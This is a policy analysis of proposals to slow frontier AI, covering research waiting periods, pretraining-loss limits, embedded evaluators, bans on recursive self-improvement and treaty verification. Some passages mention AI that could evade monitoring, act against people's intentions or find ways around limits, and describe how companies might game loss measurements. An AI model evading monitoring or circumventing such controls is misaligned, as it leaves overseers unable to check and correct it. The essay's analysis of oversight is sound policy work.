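| Limit on capability growth | How fast abilities improve | Test scores of all models, including unreleased ones |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI that builds better AI | What the research is about and how much of it AI does |

### A delay before new models may do research

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more generally.

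The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model with significantly greater abilities before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei's reason is that self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, which nobody considers dangerous, while a model that built its successor without human help would be at the other extreme. With a fixed delay, nobody has to decide where between the two the danger begins.

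Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this period is far shorter than the one Amodei recommended for everyone, though Anthropic may lengthen it.

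The delay sets a minimum time between generations of models when each helps to build the next:

time between generations ≥ waiting period + time to build the next model with the new one's help

Building a new model today takes much longer than 14 days, because pretraining alone takes weeks or months, so a 14-day wait changes little. But if AI could eventually build a successor in a day or two, the waiting period would account for most of the time between generations. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing runaway acceleration than to slowing the present pace.

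In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if all progress stopped during the waits, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, and six 90-day waits about a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could keep working.

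Häggström also objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down whatever its competitors do. But if Amodei keeps his condition, the length of the wait depends on whether competitors can check on one another.

Checking whether a cooperating company used a new model internally before the wait was over should be fairly easy. Larsen and Dean propose that the company log details of each job on its chips, such as the user, the time, the model and, for some kinds of work, a transcript. An auditor could search these logs for jobs that used the new model too early. If the rule barred all internal work with the model except safety tests, nearly any other use in the logs would be a violation. Anthropic's version allows other uses, so someone would still have to judge whether a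 particular coding session was helping to build a better model.

The agency would also have to define when the time period starts. Developers often keep refining a model after its main training run, so training may have no obvious end date. A series of updates could also add up to a large advance even if none was significant by itself.

An unwilling company would be harder to check, because the company itself produces the logs. But its researchers, who could number in the hundreds, would know which model they were using, and any of them could report a violation. The law would have to protect whistleblowers and require the company to keep its records, since a 14-day violation would probably be over before an investigation began.

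A rival state could break the waiting-period rule with hardly any outward sign. If it kept a training run secret, other governments would not know when the waiting period should begin. Even if they knew, the state could copy the finished model to about 100 H100s and run roughly 1,000 research agents. The waiting period would then be as hard to verify as a ban on the research.

### A limit on pretraining loss

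OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers would agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

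The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the model's probability for each correct token. A loss of 0.90 means this probability was typically about 41 percent, since e^(−0.90) ≈ 0.41, and a loss of 0.70 means it was about 50 percent.

An important advantage of this limit over a training-run cap is that governments would not have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve, because a model that improved through better pretraining methods would also have a lower loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an evaluator at METR who made a similar point, that loss is a better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

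Measuring loss also takes little compute. A model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token would use 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to process a text of 10 million tokens, which takes one H100 less than an hour and a half at 40 percent of its top speed. The checker needs the model and a secret text, but does not need to know how the developer trained the model.

#### What loss leaves out

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in December and published the company's loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

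Pretraining loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI models on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

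*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also describes GPT-4o and o3 as having roughly the same loss, but the gap between them is 22 points. If 7 points equal a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated for a similar index, that gap represents about a 30-fold gain. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all of it. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining.

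Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make the measured loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable. Any auditor would notice this, but might not notice subtler versions. Some cases would not clearly be violations, for example if a company trained its model to predict several tokens at once for ordinary technical reasons.

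Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model themselves to bring out any abilities the company had suppressed. That would probably catch crude cheating, but it would also expose the training methods that companies and governments most want to protect. A loss limit therefore avoids the trade-off between inspection and secrecy only when the checker can trust the loss figure.

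The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also mentions Kaplan's concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

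Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.70, while the one that divides it into 1,250 has an average of 0.56. Checkers could remove this difference by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily prepare a shared test text.

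#### Choosing the number

Governments would have more trouble deciding where to set the limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. Crossing Pachocki's range from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the later rate.

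The acceleration may be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurements are at fault, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it, and that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. The later line also covers less than a year. Nobody yet knows which abilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that no one had predicted where on the scale particular abilities would appear. A small error in the chosen limit could therefore matter a great deal.

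Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because they think it would slow progress somewhat and that an imperfect common standard could improve over time. But they suspect that further training may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit. They also warn that companies would accumulate unused methods. They would like to limit pretraining research as well, which would bring back the rule that is hardest to verify.

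A cooperating company could submit every model for testing, and auditors could check an unwilling company if the law gave them access to its models, code and chip logs. A rival state could submit a weaker model and keep a better one secret. Other governments would then have to look for the chips that trained the secret model, and better algorithms would make those chips harder to find even if the loss limit stayed the same.

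### What evaluators inside a company can measure

In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for other companies and has begun working with evaluators.

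In October, METR assessed Anthropic and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider without internal data could hardly have made that correction, which shows how much good access can help checkers.

But the estimate covers only one kind of progress, and well-specified tasks leave out the open-ended judgment that much research requires. Other measures give quite different results. OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast as before. IFP found that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August, while Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had moved onto a faster trend. These figures concern different companies, dates and abilities, so they do not contradict one another, but a regulator enforcing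 a speed limit would have to choose between them, and the choice could decide whether a company was in violation.

It is even harder to determine how much of an acceleration AI caused. METR put AI's share at about 80 percent, while Tadepalli put it at less than half. A limit on the total rate of progress would be easier to enforce than a rule against acceleration caused by AI, because it would not depend on this disputed share, but it would also restrict progress made by people.

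Even the company may not know exactly how fast it is progressing. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said in November it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Kaplan wants companies to track how much AI speeds up AI research, along with models' overall ability, their skill at evading monitoring, and pretraining loss. This is sensible, but METR and Tadepalli could not agree on the first of these.

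Evaluators can also see more than they can disclose. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's public report included the company's loss figures, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Kaplan's decision to publish a loss curve a month later suggests that companies can share some of what they now withhold. Until they do, the public and foreign governments have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

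*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Evaluators invited by a company are an improvement on self-regulation, but the company can still decide what to show them or end the arrangement. An unwilling company would let them in only if the law required it.

### Limits in bills and campaigns

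The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of Congress, would require AI companies to host government evaluators and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall about 15-fold in that time.

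To enforce a limit on growth, evaluators would have to test the models a company uses internally, because those may be well ahead of the ones it sells. They would also need tests that stay informative as models improve, and a way to tell whether a company is holding back a model's performance. These tasks are difficult, but none requires reading every experiment.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, similarly urges governments to press companies to limit the practice until research has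 made it safe, and to invest in hardware for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

Such a ban would have to define what it forbids. Forbidding any use of AI in AI research would be fairly clear, but it would rule out coding tools that most of the industry uses every day. If the ban covered only AI that builds its successor entirely by itself, it might forbid nothing that companies do now, and a company could probably avoid it by having one person approve each stage. The useful definitions lie between these extremes, where people can disagree about how much human direction is enough.

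Jackson, who directs AI security research at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, tries in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* to separate routine AI development from true self-improvement, and asks which configurations of AI systems need stronger safeguards. Defining the line by configuration could help checkers. For example, a rule might bar models from starting a large training run or changing their own training code without a person's approval. An inspector could test the permissions on a company's computers without judging the scientific importance of the work. But approval could become a formality if agents produced more than people could review.

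Transparency rules avoid drawing this line, since companies would report on automated research without having to stop it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes confidential quarterly reports to the federal government, with figures that auditors can check and a description of how people oversee the automated work. Companies would also have to report important changes within four business days. But two months earlier, in comments on another federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that measures of recursive self-improvement did not yet exist. Larsen and Dean propose reporting shares of compute, which companies can at least count.

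### Agreements between rival governments

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that they and independent auditors can verify. This seems right for companies under a government's own jurisdiction, where courts can order them to produce records and employees can report violations without betraying their country. It is much less clear that the argument holds for a rival state.

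Their companion article addresses the incentives. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, maintain that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether this is so depends on how much each government thinks it could gain by racing alone, and how sure it is that the other will hold back. The following payoffs are invented to illustrate this:

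| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is better only when p is above one-half. Each government might prefer that both hold back, yet still race because it doubts the other will. Verification could give both enough confidence to hold back.

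If a government values racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 4p + 1, which is always more than 4p. Trust then doesn't help, and the treaty needs a reliable way to detect and punish violations. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is more plausible if leaders believe that even the winner of a race could lose control of its AI, because that belief lowers the value they place on racing alone.

Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company acknowledged that the leading laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. The missile comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles and watch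 their destruction, but nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model is gone.

IFP's recommendations suggest that much of what verification needs has yet to be built. IFP wants the government and industry to develop verification equipment together, hold prize competitions for it, and build a data center that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants American intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's permission, and it wants the government to use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures.

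A domestic limit might slow China somewhat even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. This effect would require no verification in China, but it would weaken as Chinese companies made more discoveries themselves.

Treaty limits on timing or results would spare inspectors much of the work of judging research. Governments would also have to reveal less, because they could prove that a model's loss was below a certain level without explaining how they had trained it. But inspectors can test only the models they know about. At declared sites, they could look for others by checking whether the chips had enough unexplained time for another training run.

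Better algorithms make this accounting more demanding. At a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors could rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days by accounting for a little over 71 percent of the chips' time. If better algorithms made it possible to train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 percent. They would still have to trust that the other government had no hidden site where it could train such a model or run a stolen one.
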